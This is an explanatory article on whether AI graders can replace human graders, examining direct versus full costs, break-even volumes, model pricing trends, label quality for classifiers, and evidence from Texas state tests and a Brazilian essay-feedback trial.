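# Replacing human graders with AI: cost, speed and what the comparisons leave out

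## What AI graders are and the argument for using them

Grading means judging something against set criteria and recording the result as a score, a label or a comment. An AI grader is software that does this in place of a person. Testing companies have used such software on essays since the late 1990s, mostly for large exams, because building it required a stock of answers that people had already scored. General language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can grade without those scored answers. Anyone can now give a model a rubric (the written criteria and score levels) and a piece of work, and get a grade back.

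People are paid to grade in four main settings. In school and state tests, trained scorers grade essays and short written answers. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the state's reading and writing tests, counts 9.69 million written answers in one season. At universities, lecturers and teaching assistants mark exams and assignments, and are usually expected to give students comments as well as a number. In workplaces, managers assess what employees produce, and in hiring, recruiters sift job applications. Firms have begun to use AI for both, according to *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), a study of how people respond to an AI assessor.

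The remaining setting is the labelling and rating of text. AI companies pay people to rate their models' answers, and researchers pay people to score what participants write. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) instead used a language model to list the valid arguments in each participant's essay, and one of the researchers scored a sample from 100 participants by hand as a check. A wrong grade in this setting spoils a dataset or a benchmark, rather than directly affecting a student, an employee or an applicant as it does in the other settings.

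### How people produce a grade

The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes the preparation for scoring live answers on a state test. Educators take real answers from a trial of the question, agree on a score for each, and pick out "anchor" answers that show what each score level looks like. Scorers study the anchors, practise on more answers, and must then pass a qualification set. McClellan's *Constructed-Response Scoring* (2010) describes a stricter version from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American test maker. Raters there requalify at the start of every shift, and anyone who fails twice sits that shift out.

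When people score the Texas tests, a second reader scores a quarter of the short answers and every essay. If the two readers differ at all on a short answer, an expert decides the score. If their essay scores are within one point of each other, the student receives the sum. If the gap is wider, an expert scores the essay, and that score counts double.

Supervisors also recheck samples of each rater's work and slip in answers that experts have already scored. McClellan explains that second readings alone are not enough, because two raters can agree and both be wrong in the same way. Only the planted answers test whether a rater's scores are correct. The same caution applies to AI graders, since people mostly judge them by how often they agree with human graders.

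University marking has lighter quality controls. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) describes graders trying the rubric on a few sample answers, revising it when students do something unexpected, comparing borderline cases and auditing the totals. Human graders' wages therefore cover quality control as well as reading, and a fair cost comparison has to account for whether the AI bill covers anything equivalent.

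### Scoring engines and language models

A scoring engine is a statistical program that predicts the score a human would give to an answer to one particular question. In Texas a contractor, Cambium Assessment, builds the engine in roughly these steps:

1. People score a sample of answers. For the original system the state gathered 3,000 answers that had gone through two rounds of human scoring, as The Texas Tribune (2024) reported.
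2. Software turns each answer into numbers called features. Some describe writing quality, such as spelling, grammar and sentence variety, and others capture meaning.
3. A statistical procedure finds the combination of features that best reproduces the human scores. Cambium uses 70% of the sample to fit its models and 15% to combine them. It tests the result on the last 15%, which played no part in the fitting.
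4. For each new answer, the engine computes a probability for every possible score and outputs the most probable one.
5. A further model estimates how likely that output is to match a human's score. Answers near the bottom of this confidence ranking go to a person.

Essay scoring is an example of step 4. One model predicts the first reader's score, another predicts the second reader's, and the engine adds the two, just as human readers' scores are added. Suppose grammar and spelling are scored from 0 to 2. For one essay, the first model gives the scores 0, 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the second gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. A total of 2 can arise as 0+2, 1+1 or 2+0, so its probability is 0.2×0.3 + 0.5×0.6 + 0.3×0.1 = 0.39. The next most likely total is 3, at 0.33, so the engine outputs 2 out of 4. Step 5 exists because even the most likely total can have, as here, a less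 than even chance of being right.

None of these steps uses the rubric. Human raters are supposed to match an answer to the rubric directly, whereas an engine uses whichever features best approximate human scores. The Center for Assessment's *Balancing Skepticism and Utility in Machine Scoring* lists this difference among the reasons for scepticism. Some features may have no evident link to the skill being assessed. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021) gives the example of whether a certain sequence of letters or words occurs in the text.

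A language-model grader needs no sample of scored answers. The user writes a prompt containing the rubric and the work, and the model returns a score, usually with reasons. Almog and colleagues used one to grade short image captions, and gave it the same instructions as their three human graders. Each caption received separate scores from 0 to 3 for being interesting, for effort and for accuracy. When they asked for all three scores at once, the model sometimes gave identical scores with identical justifications, so they sent a separate prompt for each criterion. They also made every request standalone so that earlier captions couldn't influence later grades.

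Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, put more into the prompt. For each answer in two undergraduate courses in Brussels, the model received the question, a worked solution, a detailed grading key and an image of the student's handwriting. It graded every answer five times, because the same prompt can produce different scores. The grading key took the most work. An early version offered four points for "factoring correctly", and the model gave credit for any factorisation on the page, even if it did nothing to solve the problem. The team eventually split solutions into small steps worth two or three points each. Writing the instructions offset some of the labour saved in marking.

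A scoring engine like the one Texas uses can't be built without human-scored answers, which can also be used to test it. A language model can grade a class of thirty on the first afternoon, even if the user has no trusted human grades to compare with its own. This difference is more useful than the one Texas officials stress, which is that their engine, unlike generative AI, does not "learn" from one response to the next, as Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*. A language model that receives each answer in a fresh request does not learn from one to the next either.

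### Three degrees of replacement

"AI grading" covers arrangements that save very different amounts of human time. Under full replacement, AI grades everything and no person looks at individual grades.

In one form of hybrid scoring, AI grades every answer and people regrade a chosen fraction, called the review share. Texas sends about 10% of answers to human scorers at random to monitor the engine, along with answers that look unusual or rank low in confidence. The scorers do not see the engine's score, and their score is the one used. In spring 2024 the review share was 28.2%. ETS describes other hybrids in which a person reads every answer and the machine's score is used as a check or included in an average. These can save the wages of a second reader, but they still require the first. *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), which compares language models with teaching assistants, proposes dividing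 each assignment so that the model grades the clear rubric items and people grade the ambiguous ones.

With AI drafts, the model proposes each grade and a person approves or changes it. The Brussels graders worked this way. Unlike the Texas scorers, they saw the model's scores before deciding on their own, and Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found signs of anchoring, the tendency for people's judgements to shift towards a number they have already seen.

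The reported savings vary with these differences. In the caption experiment, where the model could grade everything unaided, its fees were $11.67, compared with $6,480 for human graders. The Texas state agency estimates that it would need four to five times as many scorers without its engine. The Brussels graders, who checked every draft, saved about 23% of their time (95% confidence interval: 1% to 41%). A university that promises students a lecturer will approve every grade will not save as much as the caption experiment did, even with a cheaper model, because it will still be paying for the lecturer's time.

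### The argument for replacement

Spelled out, the case for replacing human graders has six premises:

1. An AI grade costs less than a human grade.
2. It arrives sooner.
3. It is at least as consistent.
4. It is accurate enough for its use.
5. Checking it costs little.
6. The people graded do the same work as before.

Therefore, replacement pays.

Almog and colleagues name cost, speed and consistency as the reasons an institution would switch. Cost comparisons usually measure all three, which is easy to do by adding up invoices, timing the work and running the grader twice. They usually assume that the grader is accurate, that checking its grades costs little and that people's behaviour won't change.

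The gap between the two halves is the gap between direct cost and full cost. Direct cost means wages for human grading, or model fees and computing for AI grading, and nothing else. Full cost adds set-up, validation (measuring the AI grader against trusted human grades), human review, the harm that wrong grades do, and any change in the work itself. Let *h* be the direct cost of one human grade and *a* that of one AI grade. Replacement then pays when

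*h* − *a* > *F*/*N* + *r* × *k* + *m* + *w*

Here *F* is the cost of set-up and validation beyond what human grading would need, *N* is the number of pieces graded, *r* is the review share, and *k* is the cost of checking one grade. On average per piece, *m* is the extra harm from wrong grades compared with human grading, and *w* is the value lost if people produce worse work.

A price comparison gives the left side. On the right, *F*/*N* shrinks as volume grows, so AI grading suits state tests better than seminars, but the cost of review grows with every piece added. *m* could be negative if the AI grader makes fewer harmful errors than people do, and *w* could be negative if people work better for it. A complete account would also credit the AI side with the value of earlier grades.

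Of the premises that have been measured, consistency has the weakest support. The usual argument for it is that a model can stay fixed, while people tire and differ from one another. But Zhou, Wang and Li (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, had two language models grade 180 graduate software-engineering submissions and found that one agreed with itself more than the other did. The models' standards also drifted away from the human experts' as a conversation grew longer. Grading each submission in a separate request should prevent the drift, so this objection applies mostly to careless use. Human graders are not very consistent either. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reviewers typically gave the same answer widely different grades. The spread was comparable to the several grade points found in earlier research on German legal grading.

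How accurate a grade needs to be depends on its consequences. The Brussels tests could add at most one point to a final mark out of 20. School-leaving essays matter more, and in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), language models scored Estonian ones about as accurately as human raters did. The researchers still recommended leaving final decisions to people. Accuracy on one kind of work also may not carry over to another. *BenGER* applied a formal test of whether a model can replace a human reviewer, with a pass mark of 0.5. Measured against one expert's grades, a model scored 0.60 on human-written answers and 0.00 on AI-written answers. A single expert's grades are limited evidence, but the result suggests that a grader validated on human work may be unreliable when rating AI output.

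Assumptions about accuracy and checking are therefore hard to separate, because people find out how accurate the grades are by checking them. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues hoped that disagreement among the model's five scores would identify the bad grades, but they found no threshold that reliably separated real errors from harmless variation. Large discrepancies with the human graders appeared in only about 3% of comparisons, yet a person had to look at every answer to catch them.

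Cost comparisons usually depend on an unstated assumption that people will do the same work when AI replaces human graders. Almog and colleagues tested this assumption by telling some caption writers that ChatGPT would judge them and others that a person would, and the two groups wrote different captions.

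## What a human grade and an AI grade cost

In the caption experiment, grading the same captions cost $6,480 with people and $11.67 with the model, GPT-4o. Almog and colleagues paid three graduate students, who spent an average of 54 hours each grading. One of the researchers spent a day writing and running the script that sent the captions to the model.

The students worked a total of 162 hours, which comes to $40 an hour. The 208 participants wrote 20 captions each, or 4,160 in all. Human grading therefore cost about $1.56 per caption and the model's fees were about $0.003, a ratio of about 555 to 1.

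That ratio is too high for anyone who would have hired a single grader. All three students graded every caption, so the $1.56 covered three readings. One reading took about 47 seconds and cost about $0.52, and the ratio for one grader is 185 to 1. The model graded each criterion in a separate request, for a total of 12,480 requests at less than a tenth of a cent each.

The day of coding matters much more. Almog and colleagues mention it but don't say what it cost. If it cost $480, or eight hours at $60, the AI bill would rise to $491.67, nearly 98% of it for set-up. The human bill would then be about 13 times the AI bill instead of 555 times, and one student's $2,160 would be only about four times the AI bill.

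### When the set-up pays for itself

Set-up is a fixed cost: it is the same for ten captions or ten thousand. The number of grades at which an AI grader becomes cheaper is therefore the fixed cost, *F*, divided by the saving per grade, *h* − *a*:

break-even volume = *F* / (*h* − *a*)

With a $480 set-up and three human readings per caption, AI grading breaks even at 480 / (1.558 − 0.003), or about 309 captions. With one human reading per caption, it breaks even at about 930. If the set-up took five days instead of one, the break-even points would be about 1,540 captions with three readings and 4,650 with one. The whole experiment produced fewer than 4,650 captions.

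AI grading breaks even after fewer items when each item takes a person longer to grade. A teacher paid $40 an hour who spends 15 minutes on an essay costs $10 per essay, so a $480 set-up would pay for itself after about 48 essays. Human review raises the break-even point. If a person regraded 10% of the captions at $0.52 each, break-even against one reader would rise from 930 captions to about 1,030.

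The model's fee hardly affects the break-even point of 309 captions, which would have fallen by less than one caption if GPT-4o had been free. For small and medium-sized jobs, the set-up time and how often an institution can reuse the set-up matter much more than the model's price.

### Hate-speech labels

There is no independent way to tell whether the cheap caption grades were as good as the expensive ones. Labels for training software are easier to compare, because a researcher can train the same program on each set and see which version works better. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues did this in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), using German comments posted on the TikTok accounts of six political parties.

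To identify comments hostile to immigrants, people and models answered the same two yes/no questions. The first was whether the comment refers to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy. If it does, the second was whether it portrays these groups negatively. A comment counted as "anti-immigrant" if both answers were yes. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 comments for $416, or $0.083 per comment. GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, or $0.001 per comment.

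Here too the human price includes repeat readings. The researchers set aside 1,200 comments to provide reference labels and had between three and six people label each one. One person labelled each of the other 3,800. That makes 8,150 judgements at about $0.05 each. Human labelling therefore cost a little under 50 times as much as AI labelling per judgement, compared with nearly 80 times as much per comment.

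Hakimi and colleagues then used the labels to train classifiers, small programs that sort new comments into the two categories. They built these on four different language models and tested them on reference comments that had played no part in the training. The measure was macro-F1, where 1 is a perfect score. For each category, F1 combines the share of comments placed there correctly with the share of the category's true members that the classifier found, and macro-F1 averages the two categories. These are the means of ten training runs:

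| Underlying model | 3,800 human labels ($316) | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels ($4.10) | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |

With equal numbers of labels, the human and GPT-5.2 sets produced similar classifiers, except that ModernGBERT did better on the GPT-5.2 labels. The larger GPT-5.2 set produced better classifiers than the human labels on three of the four models, at roughly a tenth of the cost. The cost was a tenth rather than an eightieth because the researchers spent part of the saving on more labels. On german-bert, the extra labels made the classifier worse.

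Hakimi and colleagues also tried to make human labelling cheaper by having people label only the comments expected to improve a classifier most. This cut the cost of human labelling to $44 for 530 labels, but the best selection method scored 0.703 on ModernGBERT, below the 0.771 achieved with $28 of GPT-5.2 labels. It also did not reliably beat choosing comments at random.

The human labels in this comparison were fairly cheap. Only one crowdworker read each training comment, and the workers agreed only moderately. Three readings per comment might have trained better classifiers but would have cost about three times as much. The model's labels depended on carefully designed questions. When the researchers replaced the two questions with a single overall one, GPT-5.2 marked 30.2% of comments as hostile instead of 21.8%, and classifiers trained on 3,800 of those labels scored 0.018 to 0.050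 lower.

The tenfold saving also excludes the cost of the reference labels, which people had to produce whichever labels the classifiers were trained on. These labels took 4,350 of the 8,150 judgements, or about $222 at the average price. Including them brings the total to $416 with human labels and about $250 with GPT-5.2 labels, a saving of about 40% for a project of this size. The saving would grow with a larger dataset, because the same reference labels could be used for many more comments.

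The classifiers trained on human labels wrongly flagged about 2.1 comments for every hostile one they missed. The ratio was almost the same with GPT-5.2's labels, but about 3.2 with labels from Qwen3.5, a model anyone can download and run.

Each classifier also gives a probability with its answer, and the ones trained on AI labels were more often confidently wrong. With human labels, 2% to 14% of errors had a confidence above 90%, compared with 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with Qwen3.5's. If a hybrid system sends low-confidence answers to people, a smaller share of the errors will reach them when the classifier was trained on AI labels.

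Some of the models' labelling errors were concentrated in one subject. GPT-5.2 marked comments about border control as hostile 49 percentage points more often than the crowdworkers did, and every other model and prompt in the study over-flagged them by a similar amount or more. People who comment on border policy might notice these errors, but someone comparing only prices and macro-F1 would not, because the effect on overall scores was negligible.

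### What a usable human answer costs

Human prices can also be misleading when some of the answers paid for go unused. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, paid people to read Reddit comments and decide whether "they" referred to a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Crowdworkers who described themselves as skilled in English language cost $40.98 per 100 examples. Hartmann had to pay all 41 of them but used only 18 people's answers, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students with good marks in linguistics cost $68.75 per 100, which was more than the crowdworkers' initial price but less than their price for usable examples.

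The crowdworkers are cheaper again if the price is per correct answer. 100 correct answers cost $59.82 from the crowdworkers and $85.13 from the students. The students were right more often (80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5%), but the crowdworkers' lower pay more than made up for their errors. However, a researcher who needs labels usually can't tell which answers are wrong, so the price per usable answer is the more practical figure.

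The $93.33 figure is still rough. Hartmann dropped people who did worse than chance on a set of check questions, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. A more lenient rule would have given a lower price. Ranking people by accuracy also requires reference answers, and the figure doesn't include the cost of making them.

The best language model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, while a majority vote among the students and the self-described experts was right 86.2% of the time. Only one person beat the model, scoring 95.7%. Getting the model's accuracy from people would therefore have cost more than any of these prices suggests, unless Hartmann could have found that person in advance.

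However, the human errors were useful, which a price per answer doesn't reflect. Many people disagreed with the instructions about words such as "everyone", while the models mostly followed the instructions as written. The people's comments led Hartmann to find an inconsistency in the categories and revise them.

### Where model prices are heading

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Customers pay for the tokens they send and, usually at a higher rate, for the tokens the model writes. The fee for one grade depends on the price per token and how many tokens the grade takes.

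The best-known estimate of how fast AI costs are falling comes from the research group Epoch AI. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions, for instance, cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later.

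The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about 4.7-fold after two years. Models have been able to grade short answers for a while, so the slower rate is probably the better guide. Roodman and Bye call their benchmarks an imperfect proxy for market costs, and none of the five tests involves grading. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the yearly fall at five- to tenfold.

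These estimates are for a buyer who keeps switching to whichever model is cheapest. The price of any one model changes much less. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found from 21,024 posted prices that existing models became only about 7% cheaper a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The price of a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year, because new models offered more for similar money. It did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds that the prices of existing models do not fall. Two heavily used models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, became more expensive after their launch offers ended.

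PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI cut the input price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in the summer of 2026, from $1 to $0.20 per million tokens. Businesses are also moving to cheaper models. Fortune (2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, showing that American firms paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September. In roughly the last month of that period, the most advanced models' share of use fell from 53% to 45%.

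This creates a conflict in the case for replacing human graders, because the argument for consistency assumes that the model stays fixed, while most of the savings from falling prices go to people who change models. An institution that has validated one model would need to validate the next one too, and the saving may not justify that cost. If Almog and colleagues had switched to a model at one-tenth the price of GPT-4o and spent another $480 checking it, they would have had to grade about 190,000 captions to recover the $480.

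Longer reasoning can also cancel out lower prices. Many newer models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and the customer pays for those tokens. If a grader goes from writing 100 tokens per answer to 2,000 while the price per token falls by 80%, each grade costs four times as much as before. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that reasoning models also used to cost 10 to 80 times more per token. Competition removed that premium within two quarters, according to the paper, but reasoning models still use more tokens per answer.

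Hakimi and colleagues gave Qwen3.5 up to 16,384 tokens to answer two yes/no questions about each TikTok comment. The median comment in the full collection had 14 words, yet on 136 comments the model used all its tokens before giving a valid answer. Reasoning changed the share of comments that Qwen3.5 marked as hostile only slightly, from 32.0% without it to 30.6% with it.

It is hard to say whether reasoning has cancelled the price fall in general. Roodman and Bye measure cost per question, so their 13-fold figure already allows for longer answers, but it describes buyers who look for the cheapest adequate option. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task across the market and could not establish a decline. The data were thin, however, because Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to every earlier month. The owner of an AI grader can settle the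 question for their own case by grading a hundred pieces of work and dividing the bill by a hundred.

### Whether the fee is the true cost

Hartmann gives no dollar figure for the language models, arguing that any figure would mislead because AI companies are selling their services at a considerable loss. Hartmann adds that running the same models on a university's own computers would have cost more. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) also says that companies with spare capacity try to win customers by selling below the cost of running the models, but it does not measure the gap.

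Models that users run themselves have no fee, but somebody still pays for the computers and the electricity. *Argument Quality Annotation and Gender Bias Detection in Financial Communication* (Al Rebdawi and Alhamzeh, 2025) describes its work with two such models as free and puts GPT-4o at about $90. GPT-4o was not better value, since its scores matched the human ones about 54% of the time, compared with 61% to 64% for the other two models.

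The fee also leaves out energy use and environmental impact, and researchers disagree about how large these are. Hartmann discusses a published estimate that a language model uses far less energy, water and carbon than a person doing the same writing. The estimate covered a medium-sized model that did no long reasoning, and for the human it counted a share of the person's whole environmental footprint. A person who stops grading still eats and heats a home, so the comparison probably overstates the savings from replacing human graders.

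An institution deciding what to do this year pays only the fee, so a subsidy works as a discount. The risk is that the discount ends after the institution has let its human graders go. This matters less when the gap between the human and AI bills is large. In the caption experiment, even with the $480 set-up included, fees would have had to rise about 514-fold to wipe out the saving over three students, or 144-fold to wipe out the saving over one. The margin was smaller in the hate-speech project, where an elevenfold rise would bring the 25,974 GPT-5.2 labels close to the $316 price of the human training set, although 3,800 of them would still cost about $45 at that rate.

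## How soon feedback arrives and how many human hours remain

The case for replacing human graders also assumes that an AI grade arrives sooner. "Faster" can refer to three different quantities:

- Processing time is how long the grader spends on one piece of work.
- Waiting time is how long the person graded waits to hear back.
- Staff time is how many hours people still spend on grading, including any checks on the AI's grades.

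An AI grader can cut processing time from minutes to seconds without much changing how soon feedback arrives or how many human hours remain. Processing time is also the easiest of the three to measure, and it produces the most impressive figures. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* timed two language models as they scored published studies on four standard quality checklists. ChatGPT took an average of 19 seconds per article and DeepSeek R1 took 52. The paper puts this at about 48 times faster than people. The human average of about 26 minutes comes from earlier publications, so nobody timed people on the same articles. The comparison also leaves out how long anyone waited for the result and whether a person then had to check it.

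### Minutes of marking, weeks of waiting

Barbosa and Mauá (2026), in *Automated Essay Scoring for Brazilian Portuguese*, report that each rater for Brazil's national university entrance exam, the ENEM, marks 100 to 200 essays a day during a 20-day marking period. In an eight-hour day, that is roughly two and a half to five minutes per essay, but the 3.9 million students wait up to eight weeks for their results.

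Part of the wait comes from the number of readings. Two people grade every essay, as Ferman, Lima and Riva (2020) explain in *Experimental Evidence on Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*. A third person grades the essay if the first two totals differ by more than 100 points out of 1,000, or if the scores on any of five skills differ by more than 80 out of 200. A board of experienced graders settles any remaining dispute. The first two readings alone would keep between 1,950 and 3,900 raters busy for the full 20 days.

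An AI grader could finish the marking almost at once, but marking takes only 20 of the 56 days. If the other steps took as long as they do now, students would still wait about five weeks.

Waiting time matters more when someone can still act on the feedback, such as a student with another draft to write or an employee halfway through a project. Getting an exam result earlier doesn't improve an essay the student has already submitted.

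### A trial in 178 Brazilian schools

Ferman and colleagues tested instant automated feedback with students practising for the ENEM essay. Their 2019 randomised trial included about 19,000 final-year students at 178 public schools in the state of Espírito Santo. They assigned 55 schools to automated feedback, 55 to the same system plus human grades, and 68 to a comparison group without the system. The state distributed 8,000 laptops among schools in all three groups so that a shortage of computers would not interfere with the trial.

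Students with the system wrote five practice essays online during the year. As soon as they submitted one, they saw information about spelling mistakes and informal language, along with a bar showing which of five levels the essay had reached. What they saw next depended on their group:

- With automated feedback, the software immediately showed a predicted score out of 1,000 and a comment on each skill, taken from a stock of prepared comments.
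- With human grades, the software withheld its score. A hired grader scored the essay without seeing the software's prediction, could annotate it, and wrote a general comment. This took three working days on average, and the grader earned 3.50 reais (about $0.85) per essay.

To measure the results, the researchers combined scores from the official 2019 exam with scores from a separate essay in the same format, which a testing firm graded. Neither set came from the software under test, which matters because students can learn to raise their scores from a particular program without writing any better.

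The table shows the averages in the comparison schools and how far the other two groups differed from them:

| Outcome | Comparison schools | Automated feedback | Automated feedback plus human grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay score, in standard deviations | baseline | +0.094 | +0.094 |
| Practice essays written | 4.89 | +1.52 | +1.35 |
| Graded essays discussed individually with a teacher | 2.32 | +0.90 | +0.76 |
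| Students who found comments "very useful" | 44% | +1 point | +6 points |
| Teachers' weekly hours correcting essays | 6.05 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Teachers' weekly hours working outside school | 6.14 | −0.15 | −1.19 |

The gain was about 0.09 standard deviations, with or without human graders. A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. The gain was equal to about 17 points out of 1,000, or about 9% of the gap between public and private schools.

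The researchers found no support for their idea that human graders might help most with the skills that software judges poorly, such as building an argument. The largest gains were in the skill they consider most sophisticated, proposing a policy to solve the problem in the essay question. Scores for it rose by 0.16 standard deviations with human graders and 0.14 without.

The matching figures make "no difference" look more certain than it is. When Ferman and colleagues compared the two groups directly, human graders added 0.006 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.042. The 95% confidence interval is about −0.08 to +0.09, so the trial can't rule out that human graders nearly doubled the software's benefit or cancelled most of it.

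The benefit was also narrow. Neither version improved students' scores on a narrative essay, on other language tests or in other subjects.

### Why human graders made no measurable difference

Ferman and colleagues suggest that teachers filled the gaps in the automated feedback. Students in both groups reported discussing about 35% more essays individually with their teachers than students in the comparison schools did. If the software handled spelling and structure, teachers could talk about the argument, and a hired grader's comments on it would add little.

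This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. If teachers were making up for the missing graders, they should have discussed more essays in the schools with automated feedback alone. They did, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The automated version seemed to work best for teachers with more classes than average, who presumably had less time to do this. That result was also weak, and it disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of subgroups they had tested.

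Extra practice is a simpler explanation. Both groups wrote about 30% more practice essays than the comparison schools, which might have raised their scores whoever did the grading. The trial had no group that wrote more essays without the software, so it can't separate the effect of practice from that of feedback.

The delay may also have mattered. After the first practice essay, 70% of the students who had submitted one came back to see the human grade. By the fifth, about half did. Even if human comments were better than automated ones, they may have had little effect because so many students never read them. Ferman and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole result, since students with human graders did notice the better feedback.

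The trial therefore doesn't show that speed itself improves writing. Automated scores and comments arrived sooner than human ones but were probably worse, and the two differences may have offset each other. Testing speed alone would require giving some students the same comments three days later.

Teachers were present in every school, so the design can't show whether the software would have worked without them. Ferman and colleagues think it probably needed them. The results therefore don't justify expecting the same gain in an online course with no teacher.

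### What happened to teachers' hours

The automated version saved staff time on grading because it needed no hired graders. About 6,000 students were in the schools with human graders, and 75% to 80% of students submitted each essay, so the graders marked roughly 23,000 essays. The other 55 schools got the same measured gain in scores without that work.

Whether the software saved teachers any time is much less clear. Teachers in the comparison schools spent about six hours a week correcting essays. Teachers in the other two groups spent slightly less, but neither difference was statistically significant. For automated feedback alone, the data are compatible with anything from a saving of nearly two hours a week to an increase of more than one.

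Teachers also did not report spending more hours on individual support. J-PAL's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Learning in Brazil*, a summary by the research network that helped to fund the trial, says that teachers shifted their hours from routine tasks to individual help. The paper's evidence for more individual help comes instead from students, who said that they discussed more essays with their teachers. The teachers' and students' accounts could both be true if the discussions were short or replaced other conversations.

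Only teachers whose students had human graders reported feeling less pressed for time. In the comparison schools, 23% of teachers said the time available for teaching writing was "very insufficient". The share was 9% with human graders, but hardly different from the comparison schools with automated feedback alone. Teachers with human graders also reported working 1.2 fewer hours a week outside school, but this difference was not statistically significant.

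These answers suggest that human graders did work that the software alone left to teachers, but differences in who responded to the survey may have skewed the results. In the comparison schools, 12% of teachers did not respond, and the share was about 7.6 percentage points higher in the schools with human graders. If the busiest teachers in those schools were the ones who didn't respond, the rest would seem to have more time even if the graders had made no difference.

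Ferman and colleagues estimated how much this could matter with a method called Lee bounds. It removes the surplus respondents from the group that answered more often, once by dropping the highest answers and once by dropping the lowest. The estimated effect on work outside school ranged from 1.33 fewer hours a week to 1.03 more, so the survey doesn't show whether those hours rose or fell.

### From the trial to a statewide system

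The state chose the version without human graders. According to J-PAL's *Artificial intelligence to strengthen high school students’ writing skills*, it did so because that version achieved similar results at a lower cost and because officials thought that prompt feedback kept students engaged. In 2022 the state announced that it would extend the platform, called Letrus after the company that makes it, to every final-year student in its public schools. More than 100,000 students enrolled between 2020 and 2024.

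Students used it less than in the trial: on average, 50% submitted essays in 2022 and 60% in 2023, compared with 75% to 80% in 2019. If the gain comes from writing and discussing more essays, the average gain across the state is probably smaller than the trial's 0.09 standard deviations.

J-PAL later reported that Espírito Santo rose from 11th to first place in national writing rankings after adopting the platform, which has since reached more than a million students in Brazil. The rise is encouraging, but rankings also depend on what else changed in Espírito Santo and in other states. A new trial was going to follow 100,000 students in the state of Ceará to see whether they went to university and found jobs, but its funder, the American aid agency USAID, closed in 2025 and the trial was cancelled.

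The 2019 software predates language-model graders and, like the Texas engine, predicted scores from measured features of the text. Tests by Barbosa and Mauá suggest that current language models are better at grading the skills where such software is weakest. Barbosa and Mauá compared several kinds of AI grader on practice ENEM essays, measuring agreement with human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For argumentation, the feature-based programs scored 0.26 and 0.35, and the best language model scored 0.73.

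A language model can also write comments about the particular essay. Teachers might then have fewer gaps to fill, in which case automated feedback can do more now than it did in the trial. But they might also trust fluent comments too readily and discuss fewer essays with students. The trial can't show which is more likely, because its software couldn't write such comments.

### How checking limits the saving

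Nobody had to approve the automated grades in Brazil before students saw them. When people do check an AI grader's work, the time they save depends mainly on the checking. Let *t* be the time a person needs to grade one piece from scratch, *c* the time needed to check one AI grade, and *r* the review share. Then:

human time per piece = *r* × *c*

share of staff time saved = 1 − (*r* × *c*) / *t*

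Neither formula includes the model's processing time. If a person checks every grade and each check takes half as long as grading from scratch, the saving is 50% whether the model needs a minute or a millisecond.

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*, used 414 transcripts of Mandarin speakers aged 3 to 88 telling a story from pictures. For each transcript, a grader had to decide which of 17 story elements the speaker had included, such as a character's goal, an attempt to reach it and the outcome. A trained person takes about 10 minutes per transcript, or 69 hours for the whole set.

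DeepSeek R1 annotated all 414 transcripts in about three hours, for less than five yuan (under a dollar). People then checked every transcript, which took an average of three minutes each, or about 21 hours. Zhao and colleagues put the total at 24 hours, a 65% saving in time.

That total includes both computer time and human time. Staff don't have to watch the model work, so their time fell by 70%, from 69 hours to 21. The formula gives the same answer, with *r* = 1, *c* = 3 and *t* = 10. A faster model would not have saved any more staff time, but cutting each check from three minutes to two would have saved another seven hours.

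The 69 hours are an estimate, since nobody annotated the full set by hand. The saving also excludes the time specialists spent writing and testing the prompt. More importantly, the paper doesn't measure how many of the model's errors the three-minute checks caught, and a check can save time by missing mistakes.

Zhao and colleagues suggest leaving the easy elements to the model and having people concentrate on the hard ones. On a sample of 64 transcripts, DeepSeek R1 agreed with people almost perfectly about when the story was set, but much less often about whether a character had attempted something. Models tended to mark an attempt whenever they saw an action verb, even if the speaker had said only that the character wanted to act. Dividing the work this way might save less time than it seems to, because a person who checks only the attempts still has to read much of the story.

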